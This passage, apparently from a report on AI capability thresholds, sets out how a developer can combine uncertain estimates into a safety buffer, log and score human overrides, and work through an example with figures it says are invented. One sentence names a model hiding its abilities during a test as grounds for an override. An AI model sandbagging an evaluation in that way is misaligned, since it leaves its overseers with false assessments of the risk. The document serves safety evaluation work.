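Combining separately cautious allowances can make the buffer several times too large. The people who set the allowances may also pad them without saying so. If four teams each make their multiple 30% larger to be safe, the buffer grows by a factor of 1.3⁴, or about 2.9. A developer that keeps acting on models nowhere near the threshold may eventually abandon the system.

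To prevent this, the developer can ask each team for an unpadded best estimate and its likely error, then add a single margin for caution to the total. This also makes clear who chose the level of caution.

### Combining the two methods

Together, the replies to these objections form a procedure that uses both judgment and calculation. No AI company appears to have published a similar one.

1. Different people estimate each source separately, giving a central value and a standard deviation.
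2. The developer combines the estimates with a published formula, including the correlations and a reserve.
3. Decision-makers may override the result, but they must record the size of the change, the reason and their names before they know the outcome.
4. After the next round of tests, someone independent scores the original estimates and the override.

Suppose a model's time horizon in some dangerous skill is 1.5 hours and the threshold is 192 hours, seven doublings away. The developer expects to need 7.5 months before it can act on the next test. The expected shortfall and all the standard deviations below, except the one for noise, are invented.

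| Source | Expected gain (doublings) | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| Growth between assessments | 2.1 | 1.0 |
| Elicitation shortfall | 0.5 | 0.7 |
| Post-release enhancement | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| Benchmark noise | 0 | 0.57 |
| Reserve for unlisted sources | 0 | 0.6 |

The expected gains add up to 3.2 doublings. If growth, shortfall and enhancement have pairwise correlations of 0.5, the standard deviation of the total is 2.06. The one-sided 95% allowance for uncertainty is 1.645 × 2.06 = 3.4 doublings, so the buffer has to be 6.6 doublings. The model clears it by 0.4. Assuming independence would have given a buffer of only 5.8, so the developer should publish the correlation along with the other figures.

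Suppose a researcher reports that a new training method has worked unusually well in small experiments. The growth estimate came from an older trend and doesn't include the new method, so the decision-makers add one doubling. The buffer rises to 7.6 and the developer has to act.

Research on experts suggests that such overrides should be rare. Kuncel and colleagues report that experts' insights beyond what a formula captures usually add little or nothing to its accuracy. The psychologist Paul Meehl described the clearest kind of exception. A formula may predict that a man will go to the cinema this week, as he nearly always does, but anyone who knows that he has just broken his leg should ignore the prediction. Evidence that a model had hidden its abilities during a test would be a comparable reason to override a buffer, but a general feeling that the number is too high would not.

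An override that wrongly enlarges the buffer wastes the company's time and money, while one that wrongly shrinks it may leave a dangerous model without safeguards, so it makes sense to treat them differently. The responsible officer could be free to enlarge the buffer but need outside approval to shrink it.

The developer can score overrides with the penalty rule described earlier for experts' limits. If the total gain turns out to be 5.0 doublings, the original limit of 6.6 gets a penalty of 0.08 and the override's limit of 7.6 gets 0.13. If the gain is 7.2, the original gets 0.57 and the override 0.02. One case proves little, but after twenty the developer could see whether its overrides had helped.

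Cotra's forecast for 2026 is a small, real example of a recorded override. The long-run trend implied that the best time horizon would be somewhat under 20 hours by the end of the year. Cotra raised this to 24 hours because recent growth might have been faster, and published the reason and a range. So far this adjustment has held up better than her later jump to more than 100 hours. Neither forecast can be scored properly, because METR changed its tasks. To score its own overrides, a developer would have to keep some of its old tasks in each new test.

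If an override leads the developer to stop training, the growth estimate also can't be scored, because nobody learns how much the next model would have gained. The developer can still check the shortfall and the noise, because those concern a model it already has, and it can keep measuring enhancement on the same weights.
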